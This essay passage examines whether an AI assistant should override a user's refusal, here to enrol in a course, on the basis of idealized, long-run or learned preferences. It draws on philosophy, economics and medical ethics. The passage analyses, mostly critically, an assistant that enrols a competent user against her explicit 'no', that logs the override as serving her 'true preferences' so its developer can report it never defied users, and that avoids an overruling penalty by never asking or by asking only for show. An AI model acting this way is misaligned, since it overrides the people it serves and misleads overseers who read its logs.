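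Refusing again may not help Mara. She probably won't know any more about the course tomorrow than she does today, so the assistant could count two refusals as roughly one, as it could if it blamed both on a single bad mood.

The more ambitious the idealization, the less the assistant can learn about it from her behaviour. If her idealized self were so different that her answers were right only half the time, her refusal would be no evidence at all. The assistant would remain 90% confident, and enrolling her would be worth 7.

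This target also changes the result of the preference test. The assistant would act differently if Mara's idealized preferences changed, but not if only her present ones did. The present Mara might therefore be neither the authority nor the standard. To justify this, a designer needs a reason why the idealized Mara's verdict should count for more than Mara's own.

### The ideal adviser

Several philosophical theories might supply such a reason. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" for the full-information views of John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, which go back to a suggestion by Henry Sidgwick. On these views, what is good for Mara is what a fully informed version of her would want the actual Mara to pursue. This adviser knows what it would be like to live each of the lives open to Mara.

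It matters that the adviser is choosing for someone else, because a Mara who already knew everything would have no use for the course herself but might still want the actual Mara to take it. The theory also makes Mara's good depend on her own psychology instead of on a list someone else drew up.

Rosati observes that such a view appears to give us a standard for comparing very different lives, even if we can't use it to make our own choices. An assistant that targeted idealized preferences would be trying to use that standard. But a theory of what makes a life good for someone doesn't by itself give anyone else permission to impose that life, so a developer who accepted the ideal adviser view would still need an argument for letting the assistant overrule Mara.

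The theory has problems even as an account of what is good for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He writes that the limitations it removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). For example, Mara might enjoy the course partly because she slowly discovers that she can do something difficult. An adviser with nothing left to discover might not be able to appreciate this.

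A defender can answer that full information includes knowing what it is like not to know. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes the adviser as understanding each possible life imaginatively as well as intellectually. But the adviser would then need a vivid sense of what Mara's ignorance is like while knowing everything she doesn't know, and it is unclear whether one mind could have both.

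Rosati's own objection is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that a fully informed self may have no authority over her. Beaulieu explains part of Rosati's reasoning in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*. The theory identifies a person with her current motivations, but people also have ideals about what kind of person to be, and these can conflict with their motivations. Mara might be easily drawn to qualifications and wish that she weren't. More information about the course could strengthen the attraction without showing that she was wrong to resist it. Beaulieu replies that the theory can count a person's ideals among her motivations. That may rescue the theory, but an assistant would still have to decide how much weight to give those ideals against her other motivations.

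David Enoch raises a more basic challenge in *Why idealize?* (2005). The time doesn't depend on a watch, so a flat battery can make the watch wrong, which is a reason to keep the battery charged. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be no such reason. Enoch argues that theories which base value on people's responses face the same difficulty. Their defenders can't say that idealized responses are better at detecting what is valuable, because on these theories the responses make things valuable.

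*Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* responds to a reply by Sobel. There is a fairly good answer for plain mistakes of fact. Fred wanted the diamond and asked for box A only as a way to get it, so correcting him serves a desire he already has. This answer doesn't help the man under the boulder, who has two desires and needs to know which should take priority.

Designers face a practical version of Enoch's question. If they trust the idealized Mara because she is better at recognizing what is good, then the standard is what is good, and her answer is only evidence of it. If there is nothing for her to recognize, they need some other reason to prefer her answer to the actual Mara's.

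### Coercion in the name of a "real" self

*Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin's 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, explains the risk in arguing that no such reason is needed because the idealized Mara is Mara at her best. Berlin begins with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People often say that they can be slaves to their passions as well as to other people, which suggests that each person has a higher self that reasons and plans and a lower self that gives in to impulse. If the higher self is the real one, somebody else can claim to know what it wants.

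Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as justice or public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Someone who does this can admit that he is ignoring a person's wishes for that person's own good. Berlin objects when he claims instead that the person has therefore chosen the goal, in spite of everything the person says and does. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a person would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. On this view, whoever uses force has nothing to justify, because nobody has been coerced.

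The difference could show up in the records of Mara's assistant. If the assistant logs that it overrode her refusal for her own good, she can complain and someone can ask for a justification. But if it logs the same act as carrying out her true preferences, the developer can report that the assistant has never acted against a user's wishes.

In a mailing list post, Yudkowsky comes close to taking the further step Berlin describes. He writes that humanity's extrapolated volition is "not an external thing" that a correctly working AI tries to satisfy, because setting the AI in motion is itself an act of that volition. He is nearer to Berlin's own view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where he says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred was protesting.

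A developer could point out that the people Berlin feared thought they already knew what everyone's real self wanted, whether it was duty, wisdom or a just society. An assistant would start from Mara's own beliefs and history, and might reach a different conclusion for her neighbour. This does make the assistant less like a preacher. But the developer still chooses which changes count as improvements, such as more information, more consistency or a calmer mood. Berlin remarked that with enough redefining of the human being, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes," and that applies here too.

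### Which idealized self?

If every reasonable way of improving Mara led to the same preferences, the developer's choice wouldn't matter much. Carlsmith doubts that we can count on this. He says a version of him with full information would be nothing like him, and would probably need a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines this being, "galaxy Joe", wanting to fill a world with intricate mirrored machines that compute something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe tells him it is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, but probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe says that would be a terrible mistake, and by hypothesis Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. That agreement doesn't settle whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly astray.

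Smaller changes raise the same question. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he may see that conversion as a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards he would see it as an insight. He can't decide whether his idealized self should have read the book without already favouring one of these views.

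Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right procedure:

- The first ignores the person's own attitudes and relies on something like full information. But complete knowledge of the facts doesn't settle how to resolve a conflict between two values. Adding empathy or calmness might settle it, but someone has to justify those additions, and the facts don't show why a cool hour is better than a hot one.
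- The second uses the procedure the person favours now. She may be torn between several, or she may favour one that would leave her permanently deceived. It also gives her opinions about reflection priority over everything else she cares about.
- The third uses the procedure her idealized self would favour. This is circular, like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by using the best voting system.

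The order of events during reflection could also matter. Imagine one Mara who begins by reading about careers, and another who begins by spending a month with friends and comes to value making her own decisions. Both eventually learn the same facts, but they may still disagree about the course. Suppose the assistant simulates ten such reflections and weights them equally. If seven favour the course, enrolling her is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1. If six do, it is worth −2. A developer who chose slightly different starting points for the simulations could therefore reverse the decision without learning anything new about Mara.

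Carlsmith concludes that a person's idealized selves are candidate advisers, and that she has to choose which of them to listen to, if any. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self and the procedure that produced it. On this view, some questions about what Mara values have no answer until she makes a choice, so an assistant couldn't estimate the answer beforehand, even with better data or a better model of her.

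Idealization may still be useful. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, and that they could agree about some things even if they don't fully converge. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend his life eating bricks. Widespread agreement of this sort could help people avoid serious mistakes, much as Yudkowsky's rule gives more weight to distant selves who object to something than to those who want it done.

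Some people go further and argue that it is rational to bet that reflection converges, since they lose nothing by following it if it doesn't. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that this is only true for people who don't yet have firm values. Someone already committed to a way of life can lose it by deferring to a procedure that leads to an arbitrary result.

The discounting can also extend to what people would want on reflection. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes a tendency in discussions of AI risk to see more and more agents, including humans, as too untrustworthy to reshape the universe according to their values on reflection. A designer who shared this distrust would need a standard other than what people would want on reflection.

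### Who judges that the condition has been met?

Defenders of idealized targets can add conditions that tie the ideal to the actual person. For example, they could let her choose how her preferences are idealized. Mara might tell the assistant to consider what she would want after a good night's sleep and a talk with two former students, and to ignore more exotic changes, such as a vast increase in her intelligence.

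But if the assistant discounts Mara's refusal because she is poorly informed, it should arguably discount her choice of procedure for the same reason. If it accepts that choice as final, it is treating one of her actual decisions as binding, and its designers have to explain why her refusal isn't binding too. The assistant also has to judge what she would say after the sleep and the conversations, unless it waits until she has had them and asks her.

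Another condition is that Mara must endorse the result later. This would allow the assistant to enrol her against her will if she will be glad of it afterwards. Carlsmith thinks such endorsement is too easy to obtain. A process that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could also convince him that it had helped him see the truth.

The course needn't do anything so sinister to Mara, but a year of it will help shape the person who later judges it. She might be glad she went, but if she would have been just as glad to have stayed at home, her gladness wouldn't show that the assistant was right to overrule her. She can judge only after the year is over, so the assistant has to act on a forecast of whether she will endorse its decision. If she could leave after a trial week, her actual opinion would replace some of the forecast, though she would still have spent the week on something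 she had refused.

The assistant could also idealize only in small steps. Yudkowsky recommends this for people who help one another, because people extrapolate badly and have a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives. He writes that a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the other person would readily agree. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that. Under this rule, the assistant could correct Mara if she thought the course cost twice as much as it does, but it couldn't rely on a conclusion that she would accept only after changing her idea of a good life.

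However, a series of small steps can cover a long distance. Suppose the assistant takes ten steps, each of which it predicts Mara would accept from where the previous one left her, and each prediction has a 95% chance of being right. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The actual Mara can judge only the first step, so the assistant has to imagine the versions of her who approve the rest. Adding more checks doesn't settle the matter. Carlsmith imagined copies of himself spending a thousand years on each step and found that there was always room for another layer of checkers.

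The assistant can avoid this by stopping after each step and asking Mara. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, including handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond to box A, and opening both boxes so that he can look. Only the last lets Fred see his mistake and choose again. Similarly, the assistant can tell Mara what the course costs and what former students thought of it, and then ask again. She judges whether she now knows enough, and her answer stands. But by then the assistant has stopped acting on her idealized preferences and gone back to giving her information and following her instructions.

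Some people won't listen to the information. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred makes a dangerous wish to a genie. When the genie tries to explain the danger, Fred orders it to stop talking back and obey. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between a genie that grants such a wish and a murderer with a gun. That is a good reason for a machine to refuse a disastrous order, even from someone who insists. It is a much weaker reason to override Mara, because the genie can protect Fred by doing nothing, whereas her assistant has to do something she has told it not to do.

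## What if present choices conflict with long-run preferences?

Long-run preferences are what a person wants for her life over years. They are less hypothetical than idealized preferences, because Mara will have opinions next year about what she did this year, while her idealized self will never exist. Long-run preferences often conflict with everyday choices. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, for example. An assistant that learned only from that person's purchases would infer that they value cigarettes, and it could predict next week's purchases very well on that basis.

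### Preferences that reverse

A machine needs some account of temptation before it can tell a lapse from a preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use hyperbolic discounting, a formula from psychology. A reward worth U that arrives after a delay d counts now as

U / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (about 3.44 against 3.23). When the thirtieth day comes, the same person changes her mind and takes the $100.

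Someone with this pattern may be a *naive* planner, who assumes her future self will rank things as she does today, or a *sophisticated* planner, who knows her future self will be just as impatient as she is now and plans around it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* planner, who sticks to her original preferences. It proves that all three behave alike under exponential discounting, where each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. A machine that assumes exponential discounting therefore cannot represent giving in to temptation.

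### One walk, several preferences

Evans and his co-authors illustrate this with two people looking for lunch. Alice sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop and goes in. An identical donut shop was slightly nearer to where she started, so if she wanted a donut all along, she chose a poor route.

An example with invented numbers shows how temptation explains the walk. Let k = 1 and let a donut be worth 10 to her. The nearer donut shop is five steps from her starting point, the one on her route is six, and the café is eight. If the café is worth 20, it counts as 20/9 ≈ 2.2 at the start, against 10/6 ≈ 1.7 for the nearer donut, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, a donut counts as 10 and the café, now two steps away, counts as 20/3 ≈ 6.7, so she goes in. With these distances, a naive planner takes this walk only if the café is worth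 between 15 and 30. Below 15 she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above 30 she would have walked on to the café.

Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated. She takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop, and reaches the café. What a machine infers from either walk depends on what it is prepared to assume:

| Explanation | Alice ends up in the second donut shop | Beth takes the long way to the café |
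|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | She could want either, and chose her steps badly | She probably wants the café, and chose her route badly |
| Temptation | She prefers the café and gave in | She prefers the café and doesn't trust herself near donuts |
| False belief | She wants a donut and didn't know the nearer shop was open | She wanted the noodle shop and didn't know it was closed |
| Plain preference | She likes the second shop's donuts better | She likes a long walk |

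Evans and colleagues gave these walks to human judges. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café before, and they rated explanations involving temptation highest. In another, 71 people saw a single walk with no background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. So the judges needed to know something about the walker's history before they favored temptation as the explanation for the donut.

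A third experiment showed 50 people three walks by the same person. Two ended at a donut shop, and one took the long way round to the café. A model that leaves out temptation infers that this person prefers donuts. The model that includes temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, and 54% of the participants (±7 points) also chose the café.

This is decent evidence that people don't simply count choices, but weak evidence that the café was the right answer. The judges split almost evenly, and the walker was invented, so there was no real preference for them to identify. Evans and colleagues themselves want a standard for such algorithms other than human judgments.

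The model also excludes impatience from a person's preference, because it defines that preference as U, the value before discounting. Any choice it attributes to impatience is therefore treated as a departure from what the person prefers. Suppose Mara's course requires effort worth 4 immediately and brings a benefit worth 14 a year later, which gives the net value of +10 for a good course. If k is 0.5 per month, the benefit counts as only 14/7 = 2 tonight, so she says no. Asked about the same course starting in a year, she weighs an effort of 4/7 ≈ 0.6 against a benefit of 14/13 ≈ 1.1 and says yes.

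If a user says yes to an event next year but no to one tonight, the assistant could conclude that she "really" wants to go. But she may just have a hard year ahead of her, or find it easy to agree to things that are far off. Even if a discounting formula describes her exactly, someone still has to decide that her "yes" expresses her preference and her "no" doesn't.

### Is there a rational person inside?

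Behavioural economists have faced this problem for longer than AI researchers. Many of them treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this method pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology offers no basis for believing such an agent exists.

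In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could then sell it back. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12, and the sellers at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

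To test the claim that a better reasoner would know what he prefers, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has the tastes of an ordinary man, Joe, but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. Joe picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health benefits of the fruit and the pleasure of the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent one without any error of reasoning. He could also force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but he would be inventing it, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

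Appealing to a slow, reflective part of the mind doesn't help much either. On the usual theory, that part evolved later than the fast, automatic part and helps when the automatic part runs into difficulty. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect a part with that supporting role to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends reconstructing preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality (roughly, whether someone's attitudes fit together) instead of how she reasons. This may avoid the implausible psychology. But a student could make her attitudes fit together by valuing the mug at either price, so an assistant couldn't tell from coherence alone which of her choices to disregard.

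The critique acknowledges its limits. It accepts that if two companies sell identical electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has surely made a mistake. It also allows that a model with two competing selves may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. That person's own conduct shows the conflict, and so does Beth's when she takes a detour to avoid the donuts. Mara has only said no, so unless she has tried to enrol before and regretted backing out, the assistant has found a conflict only in its own model of her.

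Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest description of what economists do, *regularisation*. A planner who needs consistent preferences for a calculation can adjust someone's answers to make them consistent, without claiming to have found what she truly wants. A developer could do the same for Mara, but could then no longer claim that overriding her corrected an error.

### Predicting what patients would choose

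Doctors have to act on estimated preferences when a patient can't speak. The usual standard is *substituted judgment*, under which a relative or other surrogate decides as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice should be followed.

Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies, covering 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want, for instance after a severe stroke, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers and were wrong about a third of the time. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand may not help. *I Wish I Knew* summarizes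 research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to admit that they didn't know.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would infer a patient's wishes from surveys of people similar in age, education, religion and other traits. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a working version, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older adults. Three models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used what a hospital record would probably contain, and the third added personal attitudes. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

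That figure needs a comparison with the simplest possible guess. If 70% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always answered "yes" would score 70% without using any information about them. The program's advantage over the partners is more informative, though it may reflect how poorly the partners predicted as much as how well the program did.

Language models might do better because they can use what a particular patient has written or said. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed such a system in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), partly in answer to critics who felt that statistics about similar people don't respect the individual. They still had no completed and tested prototype when they published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Their most encouraging result comes from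 outside medicine, where a language model given interviews with people predicted the interviewees' attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. Nolan, Balch and colleagues tested language models on medical decisions in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, but they used simulated cases rather than real patients.

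Patients' wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A program could reproduce a patient's earlier answers perfectly and still miss what she would want now. Nobody can check the prediction afterwards, either, because the patient may die if doctors withhold treatment. Even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind, so her answer then doesn't prove what she would have said before it.

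Some critics want certainty before anyone relies on a prediction. Earp and colleagues reply that no relative could meet that standard. Other critics say that a language model can't grasp a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows exactly why. Both replies are good on the factual question of what the patient would want, but they leave open who should decide. Earp and colleagues want the system to inform relatives and doctors, and *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related research, finds warnings in nearly every study against letting a predictor replace them.

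Relatives also feel strongly about this, but not always on the patient's behalf. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. Even so, a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five surrogates wouldn't use even a perfect predictor, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

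Mara's case differs in an important way because she can speak. A predictor is meant for patients who can't, and even its strongest advocates don't propose using it to contradict a competent patient who has just answered the question. Earp and colleagues also pass on a suggestion from two of their commentators for turning a prediction into a decision. The system could draft an advance directive, a document setting out someone's treatment wishes, while she can still edit and approve it. Its mistakes would then matter less, because she could correct them.

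### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will do. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes. These predictions are a clear case of an operative value, regardless of the company's stated purpose for the feed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared this feed with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

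The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Compared with the latest tweets, the algorithm's choices expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Participants wanted to see the algorithm's *political* tweets less (−0.18), but they rated its choices slightly higher overall (0.06), which is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply gives people what they don't want. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. What users did therefore conflicted with what they said they wanted, but mostly about politics.

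Milli and her co-authors also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets they said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. The amount of hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this problem, but the researchers had then added a goal that users hadn't asked for.

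*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) goes further in that direction. Its researchers chose the goals themselves, mainly to reduce polarization, and tested five new rankings in a field experiment with 9,386 consenting users. Polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time all changed significantly. These results show that feeds can serve goals other than engagement, but they don't settle whose goals those should be.

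The audit also has practical limits. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. More importantly for Mara, a rating given just after reading a tweet is also a present choice. It may be more considered than a click, but nobody asked these users a year later whether they were glad of what they had read. An assistant that treated survey answers as long-run preferences would be making the same unsupported inference as one that treated clicks that way, though from better evidence.

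### Commitments made in advance

Beth avoided the donut shop by walking further. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) explains why she had to. Someone who knows she is impatient will still favour her present self when the moment comes. If there were no other route, Beth could ask a friend to keep her walking whatever she said at the door. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Gamblers do the same when they ask a casino to turn them away, as do some people with recurring mental illness when they authorize treatment that they expect to refuse during a future episode.

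In these cases long-run preferences prevail because the person has said they should, so the helper doesn't have to work out which self is the real one. The override also passes the decision test when the test is applied to her earlier commitment, because if she had decided against the commitment, the helper would have no permission to overrule her. A prediction that she *would* have agreed to a commitment doesn't pass, because the helper would again be relying on its estimate instead of her decision.

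Suppose Mara has a place on the course and knows that she cancels things when she is tired. On a Sunday she tells the assistant that if she asks to cancel after nine on a weekday evening, it should hold her place until noon the next day and then ask her again. The arrangement lasts until the end of term.

Ordinary consent ends when the person objects, so consent to ignoring an objection has to meet stricter conditions. Mara must be competent and free of pressure when she gives it, and understand what she is giving up. She must also have foreseen the kind of refusal it covers. She could foresee refusing because she is tired one evening, but not because of an unexpected job offer abroad. Her consent should state what the assistant may do and for how long. Holding a place overnight is easy to undo, but an assistant that could spend her savings would need far more explicit permission.

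The trigger should be something Mara can check for herself, such as the time. If she had written "when I'm not thinking straight", the assistant would have used its human model to decide when her words counted, and she would have given up the authority she was trying to exercise.

People who decide ahead of time can still be swayed by how they feel when they decide. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. Mara's Sunday enthusiasm may be as much a mood as her weekday fatigue. As a precaution, the assistant could ask her to confirm the commitment on a second occasion, in a different mood, before it takes effect. It shouldn't choose when to ask, though, because it could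 wait until she was most likely to agree.

The commitment needs a separate rule for revoking it. If Mara could cancel it on a tired evening, it would have no effect, but if she could never cancel it, a decision she made one Sunday would bind her on every later one. She can avoid both problems with a rule that lets her cancel at noon on any day, but not in the evening. She need not give a reason, and the assistant must accept her decision without estimating whether she means it. If she changes her mind, she then has to wait a night at most.

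A patient who has lost capacity can't reconsider her commitment, as Mara can at noon, so it needs an expiry date or regular renewal while she still has capacity. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never write an advance directive, and that those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. Her doctors and relatives then have to judge what she would have wanted. If Mara turns the course down for a reason that her Sunday instruction didn't cover, the assistant doesn't have to make that judgment, and her refusal stands.

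## Can the assistant learn that people want to be in charge?

The assistant must follow Mara's Sunday instruction because she gave it. Defenders of preference learning think she would be fairly safe even without one, because most people like running their own lives and a machine that learns what people like should learn that too. It would then leave decisions to Mara because she prefers that, just as it orders the coffee she enjoys.

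Probably the strongest defence of the approach is that the assistant can learn that people want to be in charge. This follows from Russell's definition of a preference. Suppose Mara watches two films of her future that differ in one respect. In the first she signs up for the course herself, and in the second the assistant does it for her. If she would rather live the first life, she has a preference for deciding, and the machine's objective already includes it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that machines must respond to human values and needs "whatever they are", so designers have no reason to leave out the preference for deciding.

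*Human Compatible* warns that people who delegate everything to machines may gradually become enfeebled. Russell told 80,000 Hours that people ask him whether his approach would eliminate human autonomy. He answered that people don't want to be enfeebled in the long run, so a properly designed machine would limit its interventions to preserve their autonomy. It might even refuse to tie someone's shoelaces, as parents do once a child is old enough to learn.

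This protects Mara only if deciding matters more to her than the gain the assistant expects from overruling her. The assistant also has to estimate roughly how much deciding matters to her.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

People usually have a practical reason to keep control, since they know what they want. Economists who study whether people also value control for its own sake have to separate that preference from the practical reason.

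Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured in two steps how much people value a decision right for its own sake. A participant held the right to choose a project and the effort put into it, with consequences for both herself and another person. She stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for her to hand over the right. This gave two gambles that she found equally attractive, one with the right and one without it. Later she valued the same gambles with no right attached. If she put a higher value on the gamble she had demanded in exchange for the right, the difference was what the right had been worth to her. Most participants valued the right beyond what it earned them.

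In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants preview logic questions for 15 seconds each, some from their own quiz and some from a partner's, and estimate the chance of a correct answer to each. Participants then chose between pairs of bets, in which one bet paid $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and the other paid $20 if their partner did. Someone who gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55% would give up $1 on average by betting on herself. The researchers could distinguish that choice from overconfidence because they had her estimates.

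By their own estimates, participants would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They actually bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, and the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to do so. This premium varied widely. In the 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, the most common premium was zero, just over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some preferred to bet on their partner even when it cost them money.

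A bet on a quiz answer isn't quite a decision about one's own life, and the partner never chose anything on the participant's behalf. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, came closer to Mara's situation. They asked each of 1,422 people online to make ten choices between lotteries, and used the answers to construct two lotteries that the person valued equally, so that choosing between them brought no practical benefit. They then measured how much each person would pay to make the choice instead of leaving it to someone else.

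| Participants | Share | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Indifferent | 19.1% | 0 |
| Would pay to have someone else choose | 27.1% | 9% |

Across the whole sample, people valued the right to choose at 5.0% of the expected value. The figure was 5.6% among the half of the sample whose answers were highly consistent, so muddled answers probably don't explain it. The value people put on choosing fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person. In a related laboratory study, Estache (2025) found that people preferred being paid for their own answer over a partner's, but the preference disappeared when a lottery picked between the two answers with equal chances. Some of what people dislike may therefore be another person taking over, so it is hard to guess how they would feel about a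 machine doing so.

### Handing decisions to an AI

Studies suggest that the preference carries over to AI, though perhaps in a weaker form. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants could delegate to an AI or to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more to the AI. The paper concludes that much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may be a general wish to decide for oneself.

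People also seem to value keeping a veto. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), between 45% and 86% of participants let an algorithm set their prices, and significantly more did so when they could override it. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment, groups earned the most when an AI was available to negotiate for them, but participants preferred an AI that only gave advice. Some explained that this left them in full control. Others just didn't trust the AI, so a desire for control can't explain the whole preference.

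*Trust in Interactions with AI Systems*, by Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, reports that most participants were happy to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it picked the highest average payoff. Clearly fewer would delegate to an algorithm that tried to infer from their past choices what they would choose now, and dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. This is one experiment with lotteries, but it is a less comfortable finding for preference learning because the less popular algorithm is the one that resembles Mara's assistant.

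How much control people want also depends on the task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication tasks than health or work tasks, and less willing when they thought delegating would make the activity less fulfilling. Many wanted the AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. These were opinions about imagined scenarios, and respondents gave up nothing by expressing them.

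The defence's first premise therefore holds, since many people care about deciding and a machine that watched them could find evidence of it. People also differ in how much they care, which gives designers a reason to learn this preference separately for each person. A rule that made every assistant ask about everything would annoy the quarter or so of people who would pay to avoid choosing.

### A price on overruling Mara

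To put the defence into the assistant's calculation, let λ (lambda) be how much Mara minds the assistant overruling her, in the same units as the value of the course. After she refuses, the assistant enrols her only if

E[U | she refused] − λ > 0

At a prior confidence of 0.99, the expected value of enrolment after her refusal was about 5.2. The assistant therefore accepts her "no" if λ is above 5.2 and enrols her if λ is below it.

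This helps Mara. With λ at 6, the assistant can leave her alone even if it still believes she has made a mistake. Her refusal is evidence about the course, but it also makes enrolling her worth 6 less than if she hadn't refused. She passes the decision test, at least while the estimate of λ stays at 6.

Designers have to be careful about what λ covers, though. If the assistant loses λ only when it acts against a refusal, it can avoid the loss by never asking. Enrolling Mara without a word is worth 9.7 on average, and letting her decide is worth about 9.4, so it would keep quiet however large λ was. The loss has to apply to bypassing her as well:

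| What costs the assistant λ | λ = 3 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against a refusal | Enrols her without asking | Enrols her without asking |
| Acting against a refusal, or without asking | Asks, then enrols her even if she refuses | Asks, then accepts her answer |

In the bottom left case, the assistant expects Mara to say yes about 94% of the time. If she does, it gets the enrolment and she has the satisfaction of having decided. It asks for the sake of that outcome, and has already decided what it will do if she says no. Someone reading its logs would see that it consults her every time.

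### Estimating the price

Whether the assistant defers to Mara now depends on its estimate of λ, and the experiments offer a rough starting point. At 0.99 confidence, the course is worth 9.7 to her on average. The 5% that Freundt and colleagues found would make λ about 0.5, and the upper figure of 15% from Owens and colleagues would make it about 1.5. An assistant that took its λ from this research would overrule her, because it would defer only if λ were at least 5.2, more than half the value of the course.

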